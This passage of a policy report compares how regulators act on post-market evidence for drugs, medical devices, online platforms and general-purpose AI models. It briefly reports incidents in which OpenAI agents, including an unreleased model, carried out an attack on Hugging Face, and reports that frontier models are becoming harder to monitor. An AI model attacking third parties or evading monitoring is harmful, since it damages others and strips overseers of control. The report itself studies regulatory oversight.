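Without an extension or an appeal, this takes at most 90 days. But the period starts only when the FDA sends its notice, so the law does not limit how long the agency may investigate first. The FDA asked for label changes on the GLP-1 drugs two and a half years after the investigation began. Companies that ignore these requirements risk fines, which under the 2007 law could reach $10 million for a continuing violation.

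### How often drug signals lead to action

The 2007 law also requires the FDA to publish a quarterly list of potential signals from its adverse event reports. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a BMJ study, examined what the agency had done by December 2021 about every signal listed from 2008 to 2019.

| Outcome | Signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, 2008–2019 | 603 | |
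| Resolved by December 2021 | 413 | 68.5% of those listed |
| Led to regulatory action | 322 | 78.0% of those resolved |
| Led to a label change | 319 | 77.2% of those resolved |
| Led to a public safety communication | 59 | 14.3% of those resolved |
| Led to no action | 91 | 22.0% of those resolved |

All but three of the 322 actions included a label change, and some of those also included a communication. Most of the 190 unresolved signals were recent, since the FDA had resolved 93% of all signals at least three years old. The 78% figure covers only signals that FDA staff had already thought worth listing, so it does not show how often adverse event reports in general lead to action.

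It is harder to establish whether the actions were justified. The researchers searched the medical literature on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015 and found 1,712 relevant publications, but 70% of these were case reports or case series, which have no comparison group. The search found relevant research on 57 of the 76 signals the FDA had resolved, and at least one study corroborated the agency's decision for 17 of those 57. Sentinel had relevant public assessments for only four signals, and none corroborated the agency's decision.

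The study offers two explanations. The FDA may have relied on unpublished evidence, possibly including trial data that companies submit in confidence, or it may have acted on signals that needed a more thorough evaluation. The agency could publish more of the evidence if it exists, or make more use of its power to require studies if it does not.

Most published studies would miss a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000, so a warning without corroboration could still be right. Four Sentinel assessments are too few to judge either the system or the FDA's decisions. A warning is easy to add, and the GLP-1 case shows that the agency can remove one when better evidence arrives. But acting on weak evidence can also do harm, because doctors may stop reading labels that list many doubtful risks.

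Montané and Santesmases (2023) studied cases in which the Spanish medicines authority had already decided to warn doctors. In *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, they examined 92 alerts from 2013 to 2019 and recorded the evidence behind each.

| Evidence behind the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | 30 | 32.6% |
| Clinical trials | 16 | 17.4% |
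| Observational studies | 8 | 8.7% |
| More than one source | 21 | 22.8% |
| Not specified | 17 | 18.5% |

Adverse event reports were therefore involved in between 30 and 68 of the alerts. Despite their gaps, they were the most common single source. Of the alerts, 44.6% led to changes in a drug's official product information, and eight led to a drug's withdrawal from the market. The study includes only alerts that the authorities issued, so it cannot show how many signals they ignored. Montané and Santesmases excluded 22 further alerts that repeated an earlier warning. The authorities had issued some of these because new data had arrived or because they had changed their measures.

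### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Manufacturers start most medical device recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. Some recalled devices stay in use. With software, a recall often means that the manufacturer issues an update or new instructions while hospitals keep using the product.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Devices backed by a clinical performance study had the lowest recall rate.

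| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Other differences between the devices account for much of the threefold gap in raw recall rates between those without a study and those with one. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% when the information was missing. The ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. The hazard of recall for devices with missing information was 1.39 times that for devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference. The type of product mattered more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of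 standalone software.

The figures also raise doubts about how much public monitoring contributed. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no report in MAUDE, the FDA's device database, and no safety notice on the websites of 18 European regulators. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports. If they missed none, the manufacturers probably found these faults through their own tests or through complaints that never became public reports. Patients benefit when manufacturers find faults this way, but an outside analyst could not have used these records to predict about half of the recalls.

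### Ordered studies and changes approved in advance

Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect more data on a device already on sale. The power covers certain moderate-risk and high-risk devices, including implants meant to stay in the body for more than a year and devices whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and must start collecting data within 15 months of the order. The FDA can normally require no more than three years of this surveillance unless the manufacturer agrees to more.

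The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2015 that the FDA had ordered nearly 400 of these studies since 2008 and that only a few per cent were complete. Most were inactive, a category that included studies merged with others and studies of devices no longer on sale. An order can therefore protect patients without producing any data, if the manufacturer stops selling the device rather than pay for a study. Nobody then learns whether the device was harmful, and regulators don't get evidence that they could have used to set rules for similar devices.

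The FDA has also said that its authority under section 522 is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much, according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank. Coleman and Pencina would concentrate monitoring on AI devices whose outputs can vary unpredictably and could seriously harm patients. For devices that adapt to new data, they propose repeating the manufacturer's original tests, and doing so less often if the results stay stable. This would be cheap, but the old test data cannot show whether a hospital's patients have changed. They also allow for extra tests on hospitals' own data, which would be more informative. Their scheme is voluntary and relies on manufacturers' fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations, so it may attract only the most careful companies.

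Makers of AI devices want to improve them after authorisation, but a significant change to a device normally needs FDA review. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

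For example, the maker of software that predicts sepsis might plan to retrain it every year on recent patient data. The plan could let the company release a new version without a new application, but only if that version misses no more cases than the old one, both overall and in each age group. The plan would not cover extending the software to newborns, so the FDA would have to review that change.

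These plans let a manufacturer update a product in response to evidence from its use, but do not require any updates. A manufacturer that never examines new data would have no reason to retrain its software. The FDA could make the plans more useful by approving them only if the manufacturer also commits to measuring the device's performance in use and acting if it falls below an agreed level.

### Commitments and fines under the Digital Services Act

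The DSA gives the European Commission a similar range of powers over very large online platforms. It can demand information, open formal proceedings, order urgent interim measures, accept commitments from a company and make them binding, and impose fines.

The TikTok Lite case shows how quickly these powers can work. In April 2024 TikTok launched this version of its app in France and Spain with a programme that let users earn points for watching videos and inviting friends, then exchange them for rewards such as gift vouchers. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks of such a feature before launching it. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its assessment. TikTok missed the deadline, and on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it two days later. TikTok also committed to withdraw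 the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments legally binding on 5 August.

The Commission worried that the programme would be addictive, especially for children. It could act without waiting for data on addicted users because TikTok had not supplied the risk assessment that the law required before launch. A duty to assess risks in advance can therefore make action on a product much faster, because the authority has to prove only that the company did not do the assessment.

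The commitments bound no other company. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against Shein, an online clothing retailer, partly over whether its own reward features had addictive effects. Three months earlier, the Commission had sent Shein a third request for information after indications that the platform was offering weapons and child-like sex dolls.

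Commitments can also settle less urgent cases. In May 2025 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's public archive of advertisements was inadequate. In December it accepted TikTok's commitments to show each advertisement in full and to update the archive within 24 hours, with up to 12 months to make the changes. On the same day it fined X, partly over researchers' access to data, two years after opening the case. Commitments are usually quicker than fines because the company agrees to them, but they end the case without deciding whether the company broke the law, so other platforms learn less about what the law requires.

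The DSA also covers AI that a platform builds into its service. Pingen reports that in January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of Grok, an AI tool, before adding features that significantly changed the platform's risks. The Commission has separate powers over the models themselves under the AI Act.

### The AI Office's enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, says providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

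1. Information: under European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its purpose and set a deadline.
2. Evaluation: if that information is insufficient, or if a powerful model may pose a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, as RGPD's *Article 92* sets out.
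3. Measures: under European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a provider's commitments binding.
4. Fines: for an intentional or negligent breach, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that this includes giving misleading information and refusing access to a model.

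The power to evaluate could give the AI Office far better access than METR had when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office request source code, model weights and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Office can also require the provider to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage. A provider facing a possible fine has at least 21 days to respond to the European Commission's preliminary findings.

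Under the law, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. This power does not mention Article 55, which requires providers to report serious incidents and assess systemic risks. The Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55, or ask it to reduce a risk after an evaluation, but it has no equally direct way to tell a provider to start complying.

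Withdrawal and recall also apply only to models that are on the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman stressed both powers in September when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. But OpenAI said it had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so there was nothing to recall. The useful measures in such a case would concern how the company tests its models.

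### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. It sent them to providers of general-purpose models and asked those with the most powerful models extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered security, safety and copyright.

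OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. A formal request matters because a company can be fined for answering it incompletely or misleadingly, a risk that doesn't apply to documents it volunteers.

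In November the Commission asked both companies for more information (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The answers to that last question could matter for every developer that relies on monitoring, because they would all face the same difficulty.

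These requests are only the first step. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then almost five months had passed since the Hugging Face breach. The FDA can take longer than that over a drug, but drugs usually don't change in the meantime the way AI models can.

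The Act's exemption for research could stop the case from going further. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. A decision either way would settle the question for other developers.

The AI Office also needs enough staff to check what companies tell it. It was adding 38 people in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and AI researchers to the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet. The letter urges the leaders to ensure full enforcement, with the Commission following its requests with every further step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also points out that the strictest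 duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Verification seems more urgent, because if the Commission relies on a company's own account, it can fine the company only for what the company has admitted.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Governments can also take a company to court. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. State officials had earlier said that the incident fell below the reporting threshold in California's AI law, but the suit lets the state pursue it anyway.

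A lawsuit may also produce evidence. The state can normally demand internal documents and question employees under oath. It could ask how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, a question that METR's agreement with the company excluded. But a case of this size can take years, the court may keep some of the documents secret, and the two sides may settle before a judge decides what OpenAI should have foreseen. A settlement could require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly or keep better records, but it would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

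## How general rules for drugs and medical devices changed

The FDA has changed hundreds of drug labels in response to reports of harm, but general rules change far less often. Monitoring deserves credit for such a change only if its evidence came first, the rule-maker cited that evidence, and no scandal or other event explains the change better. In most of the famous cases, a scandal or other event does explain the change better.

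### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in early pregnancy. In late 1961 the doctors Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney independently linked it to babies born with missing or severely shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew the drug that November. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Both doctors relied on cases they had seen or traced themselves. They could recognise the link because such defects are so rare that even a few in one city were alarming.

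Few of the children were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had repeatedly refused to approve the drug without more data. One of her concerns was nerve damage that British doctors had reported in their patients. Evidence from use abroad therefore influenced a decision about one product.

The general rule changed for other reasons. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about high prices, but by mid-1962 opponents had weakened the resulting bill. In July The Washington Post reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market. Americans also learned that the company hoping to sell it had already given it to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients. Congress passed a stronger bill that October.

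The new law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, required companies to show that a drug works before selling it. This requirement came out of Kefauver's hearings. Evidence of thalidomide's harm does not explain it, because the drug did work as a sedative, but the scandal does explain why the bill passed when it did. The amendments also required companies to report harm from approved drugs to the FDA, so monitoring was more a result of the law than a cause of it.

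### Vioxx and the 2007 statute

The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. A trial published the next year found more heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen, an older painkiller (about 0.4% of patients compared with 0.1%). Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, and Vioxx's label did not mention the finding until 2002. The decisive evidence came from a trial of about 2,600 people that tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Each year, about 15 in every 1,000 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, versus 8 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

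Adverse event reports contributed little, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. At the rates in that trial, a doctor with 20 patients on Vioxx would see one of these events about every three years, compared with about every six years if none of them took it. Nobody could notice that difference in a single practice. Health records were more useful. A team led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, analysed the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan and presented evidence of a raised risk a month before the withdrawal.

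That November, Graham told a Senate hearing that the FDA could not protect the country from another Vioxx. In its 2006 report *The Future of Drug Safety*, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended giving the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale. Congress passed the statute in September 2007, when it needed to pass a drug bill anyway because the law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees was due to expire that month.

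The trials and Graham's study came before the statute, and its supporters cited them. But the scandal over a drug that about 20 million Americans had taken explains the new law better than either. The reporting system contributed mainly by missing the harm, which led Congress to order the FDA to build the network of health records that became Sentinel.

### Transvaginal mesh

Reports of harm had a more direct effect on the rules for surgical mesh. Surgeons use this netting to support weak tissue. One use is to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, uterus or rectum bulges into the vagina. From the 1990s, many surgeons inserted the mesh through the vagina.

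The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The manufacturer of a class II device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A class III device needs premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence. Mesh was in class II, and the FDA cleared more than 100 submissions for prolapse mesh, typically without clinical data.

| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
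|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | First public warning | |
| July 2011 | Second warning and review of research | 2 years 9 months |
| September 2011 | Advisory panel recommends class III | 2 months |
| January 2012 | First orders for manufacturers to study their products | 4 months |
| May 2014 | Proposed reclassification | 2 years 4 months |
| January 2016 | Final reclassification | 1 year 8 months |
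| April 2019 | Order to stop selling the last products | 3 years 3 months |

The FDA issued the first warning after receiving more than 1,000 reports over three years, but described serious complications as rare. FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011) corrected that description. The agency counted 1,503 reports on prolapse repairs from 2008 to 2010, more than five times as many as in the previous three years. It could not tell how much of the increase came from wider use, new products or its own publicity, but it was worried enough by the reports to review the published research.

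Across 110 studies of 11,785 women, the review found that the mesh wore through the vaginal wall within a year of surgery in about 10% of women. More than half of the women who had this problem with the usual synthetic mesh needed surgery to remove the mesh, and some needed two or three further operations. The FDA found no conclusive evidence that vaginal mesh gave better results for patients than traditional repair without mesh.

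The research also shows how incomplete the reports were. Manufacturers' data suggest that American surgeons performed about 75,000 prolapse repairs with vaginal mesh in 2010. If 10% of those patients had this problem, that year's operations alone would have produced about 7,500 cases. The database received about 1,500 reports over three years for all complications combined.

FDA's 2014 proposed order, *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair*, states that continuing reports prompted the agency to reconsider the device's class. It lists reports as one of three sources for the proposal, along with published research and concerns from doctors and the public. The reports therefore meet the first two checks.

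Lawsuits are the main rival explanation for the change, since tens of thousands of women sued mesh manufacturers. But most sued after the advisory panel recommended the change in September 2011. Lawsuits may have inflated the count of 19,043 reports between 2011 and 2013, which makes it weaker evidence than the earlier figures. They may also have kept up pressure during the four years between the panel's advice and the final order. Still, mesh is the clearest case here of reports leading to a change in classification, because the FDA documented each step from the reports to the new class.

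### Why the reports were enough

The legal standard made it easier for the FDA to move surgical mesh into class III than to ban or recall it. In its final order, *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices; Reclassification of Surgical Mesh* (2016), the FDA responded to about 50 commenters who wanted it to ban mesh, recall it or suspend its use. The FDA thought it lacked the evidence for a mandatory recall, or for a ban, which requires a finding that a device presents an unreasonable and substantial risk. To put mesh in class III, it needed to show only that the risk was potentially unreasonable and that there was too little information to be confident that lesser controls would make the device safe and effective.

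The FDA therefore treated uncertainty as a reason to act. After the change, manufacturers had to prove that their products were safe and effective, and they had until July 2018 to apply for approval. In April 2019 the FDA rejected the applications for the last three products and ordered their makers to stop selling them.

Reports prompted the review of mesh for both prolapse and urinary incontinence, but the number of patients treated and comparative research explain why the outcomes differed. From 2008 to 2010, the FDA received 1,371 reports about incontinence mesh, almost as many as for prolapse. But surgeons used mesh for incontinence at least twice as often, and about 2% of those patients had mesh wear through tissue within a year, compared with 10% for prolapse. Trials had also shown that the main type of incontinence mesh worked. The panel recommended leaving it in class II, and the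 FDA did so although about 50 commenters had asked it not to.

Reports can also be filed under the wrong product. Manufacturers had filed reports of some injuries under the code for mesh, so the FDA had to infer from the type of injury, such as bleeding or a perforated organ, that the long needles surgeons used to insert the mesh were probably involved. The agency moved these instruments from class I to class II in 2017.

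The studies the FDA had ordered in 2012 came too late to inform the reclassification. According to the FDA, the final results, published in 2021 and 2022, showed that the remaining products were about as safe and effective after three years as repair without mesh. The agency still judged that the risks of mesh outweighed its benefits, because mesh can cause complications that other repairs cannot, such as wearing through tissue. That judgement is defensible, since mesh had no proven advantage and the panel the FDA consulted in 2019 had said it should work better than the alternative. But the results showed less harm than the reports had suggested, and they covered only products whose makers had stayed in the market long enough to start a study.

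### Power morcellators

A power morcellator is a surgical tool whose spinning blade cuts tissue into pieces small enough to remove through a short incision. Surgeons used it on fibroids, which are non-cancerous growths in the uterus. If a growth thought to be a fibroid contained cancer, the blade could spread it through the abdomen and greatly reduce the patient's chance of survival.

The FDA cleared the first power morcellator in 1991 but received no report of one spreading cancer until December 2013, according to GAO's *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017), an audit for Congress. The first reports arrived shortly after The Wall Street Journal described the danger, RAPS notes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA lax oversight put women at risk of cancer watchdog agency says* links the agency's interest to two married doctors, Amy Reed and Hooman Noorchashm.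 Reed learned she had cancer after an operation with a morcellator, and the couple campaigned against the device.

The database did contain other reports on morcellators. *Options on fibroid morcellation*, a literature review, cites a search of reports from 1992 to 2013 that found 31 bowel injuries and 27 injuries to large blood vessels. Six of the accidents were fatal. A surgeon can see a cut bowel, but a cancer that returns months later looks like the natural course of the disease. Hospital and physician groups told GAO that doctors would probably not have thought to report the spread of cancer, because the morcellator had worked as intended. Reporting on medical AI has the same weakness when software harms patients without malfunctioning.

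Some people outside the reporting system had noticed the danger, but nobody had a duty to bring their warnings together. GAO found 30 articles from 1980 to 2012 that mentioned the risk of spreading tissue or the need to remove every fragment. In a 2012 study of 1,091 operations at one hospital, hidden cancer was nine times as common as doctors had been telling patients. The Cancer Letter (2015) reported that in 2006 a pathologist, Robert Lamparter, had warned the manufacturer Ethicon about potential problems.

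Once the story was public, the FDA acted within months. In April 2014 it estimated that about one in 350 women who had surgery for fibroids had a hidden cancer of this kind. Earlier estimates ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. In November it recommended a prominent warning on the label, and every manufacturer still selling the devices for such surgery adopted it. One study found that use of the devices fell from 13.5% of minimally invasive hysterectomies to under 3%. A professional society thought the true risk was closer to one in 1,500 or 2,000, and doctors worried that more women would have open surgery, which has its own dangers. The same study found no increase in complications from open operations.

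By September 2016 the FDA had received 285 reports of morcellators spreading hidden cancers, but only five were about events after the November 2014 warning. Hospitals and similar facilities had filed fewer than 2% of the 285. The agency inspected five hospitals where such cases had occurred and found significant breaches of the reporting rules at all of them.

The campaign and the research changed how surgeons worked, but the general rules stayed the same. The label warning was guidance, which manufacturers could legally have ignored, and morcellators stayed in the same regulatory class. Individual doctors still had no duty to report harm from devices. Two members of Congress proposed such a duty in 2016, but Congress left it out of the health law it passed that December, according to The Cancer Letter's *GAO report* (2017).

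### PIP implants and the EU device regulation

A fraud by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) helped to produce a new law in Europe. PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Surgeons reported a growing number of ruptures, and in March 2010 French inspectors found the substitution at the factory. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had the implants.

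The reports helped prompt the inspection, but they could not have revealed the fraud, because nobody can tell from a ruptured implant what the manufacturer told its auditors. The private body that certified PIP's quality system had announced its visits in advance, which gave the company time to hide the silicone.

The European Commission began considering new device rules in 2008, before the scandal. It proposed a regulation in September 2012 and cited PIP as a reason for stricter supervision. The EU adopted the regulation in 2017, seven years after the inspection, and it took effect in 2021. It requires unannounced audits of manufacturers at least every five years, a direct response to how PIP had escaped detection. Reports helped to start the investigation, but the scandal explains the audit requirement and much of the political support for the law, so the case fails the third check.

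The regulation also provided for a European database of devices, Eudamed, originally due in 2020. Four of its six modules became mandatory only on 28 May 2026. The module for reports of serious incidents, which would be the most useful for finding the next dangerous implant, is still not mandatory.

Experience with the regulation has already led to proposals to change it. Rethwilm, Litschel and colleagues (2026) note in *From speculation to regulation* that manufacturers of some devices for children's hearts and for rare diseases have said that recertifying them would cost more than such small markets can support. The EU has repeatedly given manufacturers of older devices more time to comply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision meant to reduce costs and delays, and sent it to the Parliament and the Council. Regulators of drugs and devices collect this kind of evidence, about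 how a rule works in practice, less systematically than evidence about products.

The 2017 regulation also lets the Commission reclassify devices in response to new scientific evidence or market surveillance. In December 2022 the Commission moved brain stimulators without a medical purpose, which some people use to try to think or sleep better, from the lowest class to the highest. This came five months after six member states requested the change, whereas the FDA took more than seven years to reclassify mesh.

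But the evidence was poor. Rethwilm and colleagues found that none of the five references the member states supplied was an empirical study of the devices' safety. The regulation lists 12 side effects in almost the same order as an ethics paper and its companion report. The references linked only five of the 12 to such devices, and attributed the others to different techniques, such as implanted electrodes. Rethwilm and colleagues want lighter rules for researchers who use these devices, but anyone can check their comparison of the texts. The Commission asked its scientific committee for a full assessment in March 2024, more than a year after it had changed the rule.

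### Famous cases and ordinary ones

These cases suggest that legislatures pass new laws after scandals, while an agency that already has the power to change a classification can respond more directly to monitoring. The laws passed after scandals also tend to expand monitoring, as the two American drug laws and the EU regulation did. But people remember these cases because they involved great harm or public anger, so the cases may make scandals seem more important than they are.

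FDA's *Reclassification* provides a partial check because it lists every device type the agency reclassified between 2013 and 2025, whether or not the change drew attention outside the industry. Of the 43 device types, 33 moved to a lower class and 10 to a higher one.

| Devices moved to a higher class | Year | Entries in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlamps | 2014 | 1 |
| Mesh for prolapse | 2016 | 2 |
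| Instruments for mesh surgery | 2017 | 1 |
| Influenza antigen tests | 2017 | 1 |
| Surgical staplers for internal use | 2021 | 1 |
| Blood lancets | 2021 | 4 |

The ten entries cover only five groups of products, counting the mesh and its instruments as one. Reports of harm were central for two groups, mesh and staplers. For the other three, the FDA's main concerns were skin cancer from sunlamps, flu tests that missed infections, and lancets that spread disease when patients shared them. Evidence from use mattered for these products too, but much of it came from research and outbreak investigations.

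The case of surgical staplers resembles that of mesh but is less clear. In 2019 the FDA proposed moving staplers from class I to class II after finding 366 deaths in seven years of reports, according to MedTech Dive. The proposal also followed the press investigation into device reports that the agency had kept out of its public database. The FDA said misuse had caused some of the harm and malfunctions the rest. It completed the change in 2021, and new staplers now need review before sale (RAPS's *FDA reclassifies surgical staplers, staples after review links devices to injuries*). The reports meet the first two checks, but the press investigation may have prompted the FDA to examine them when it did.

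The closest thing to a systematic study also covers mostly obscure devices. When Congress gave the FDA authority over devices in 1976, the agency temporarily let many high-risk types already on sale use the easier route for class II. In 2009 it still had not made a final decision on 26 of them and took another ten years to finish. *Medical device risk (re)classification* (Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues, 2023) examined all 26 decisions. The FDA kept 10 types in the highest class, moved 10 down and split 6 between classes.

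The FDA often cited safety problems that had appeared in use when it kept a device type in the highest class. In the three years before its decision on automated defibrillators, for example, manufacturers issued more than 40 moderate-risk or high-risk recalls, which affected over 2 million devices. But a history of recalls was about as common among the types the FDA moved down (seven of the ten) as among those it kept in the highest class (six of the ten). A pump that supports the heart had 18 recalls of the most serious kind before the FDA moved it down for some uses, and it has had 69 since.

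Mooghali and colleagues found no decision that was based on a new clinical study, even though doctors had used many of these devices for decades. The FDA's final decision matched its advisory committee's recommendation in 25 of the 26 cases. These reviews began without a scandal because the agency had to work through a backlog of unfinished decisions. The ordinary cases therefore weaken the idea that only a scandal can change a rule. They also show that a review can happen on schedule, or decades late, without good evidence from use.

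Some reclassifications were slow because the evidence was scarce or secret. *The FDA Reclassification of Cervical Pedicle and Lateral Mass Screws* describes how reclassifying screws used in the neck took nearly 35 years, partly because of lawsuits and a lack of data. Moving contact lenses to a lower class took almost a decade, largely because the FDA relied on manufacturers' proprietary data, according to Rogers in *Regulating the Innovators*. The law requires the scientific evidence for a reclassification to be publicly available, so an agency may know from confidential files that a device is in the wrong class but be unable to use those files to reclassify it.

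Even a complete list of reclassifications leaves out devices that stayed in the wrong class. To find out how often monitoring changes a rule, a researcher would need to start with every device type whose reports rose sharply in a given year, then check whether its class had changed ten years later. Nobody seems to have done this for devices, or to have studied systematically what prompts new drug laws. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* found 139 studies published between 2003 and 2024, of which about half concerned approval and 29% surveillance after sale.

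Mooghali and colleagues suggest that the FDA set a number of serious recalls at which it would consider moving a device type to the highest-risk class. Reaching that number would not automatically change the class, and the agency would have to account for how widely people use each device. But the threshold would require a review of the evidence without waiting for a patient or newspaper to publicize the problem.

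## How general rules for online platforms changed

Online platforms send the EU far more records than companies and doctors send the FDA, and the largest platforms must also assess their own risks and pay for an outside audit every year. So far, the data seem to have changed only the rules about reporting, so the amount of data does not appear to determine how often rules change. Leaks, national politics and expert advice have had more influence on the rules on how platforms may treat their users.

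### The Haugen documents

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of pages of internal company documents to US authorities and The Wall Street Journal. The Journal began publishing stories about them that September. The best-known documents came from Instagram's own research on teenagers. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company objected that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies.

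This research was post-deployment monitoring by a company with direct access to its users. No law required Facebook to do the research or show it to a regulator, and lawmakers saw it only because an employee copied it.

The leak cannot explain the main structure of the DSA, because the Commission's draft of December 2020 already required the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, undergo audits and give vetted researchers access to data. Haugen addressed a committee of the European Parliament in November 2021, while the Parliament and the Council were still amending the draft. The final law contains several rules the draft lacked. Article 28 requires platforms to protect minors and bans showing them advertisements based on profiling, and the largest platforms must now also assess the risk of harm to people's mental well-being.

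These additions address harms described in the documents, but the Parliament had already called for limits on targeted advertising in 2020. The leak probably helped the lawmakers who wanted stricter rules, though it is hard to attribute any particular clause to it.

In Britain the influence is easier to trace. The government published its draft online safety bill in May 2021, which already included duties to protect children. A committee of both houses of Parliament questioned Haugen that October and cited her evidence in its December report. The committee recommended that Ofcom, the communications regulator, set binding minimum standards for platforms' risk assessments. The Online Safety Act, passed in October 2023, partly meets this recommendation by requiring the assessments to be "suitable and sufficient".

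Both cases fail the third check for crediting monitoring, because a leak explains the evidence's influence better than any reporting system. But the leaked evidence was monitoring data, so a legal duty to hand over internal research might have had the same effect earlier.

### Standard templates for transparency reports

The DSA requires online services to report on their content moderation at least once a year, and very large platforms to do so twice a year. At first each company chose its own file formats, labels and categories, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Since 1 July 2025, a binding regulation has required all of them to use the same templates. The largest platforms' first reports in the new format, covering the second half of 2025, were due in February 2026.

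Trujillo and colleagues describe the templates as a response to problems that researchers had found in earlier reports, but this is probably only part of the explanation. The DSA gave the Commission the power to issue templates from the start. The Commission published a draft in December 2023, about a month after the largest platforms' first reports were due and before most studies of the DSA's database came out. It also says that both industry groups and civil society had suggested simpler reporting.

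Even so, this is the best example of platform monitoring changing a general rule. The inconsistent reports came before the change, the Commission cited them as its reason, and no scandal forced it to act. The Commission did not need a new law, which helped the templates take effect 20 months after the first reports.

The audit by Trujillo and colleagues found that many defects remained, in addition to the delays and contradictory totals in the database.

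| What the rules require | What the eight platforms did |
|---|---|
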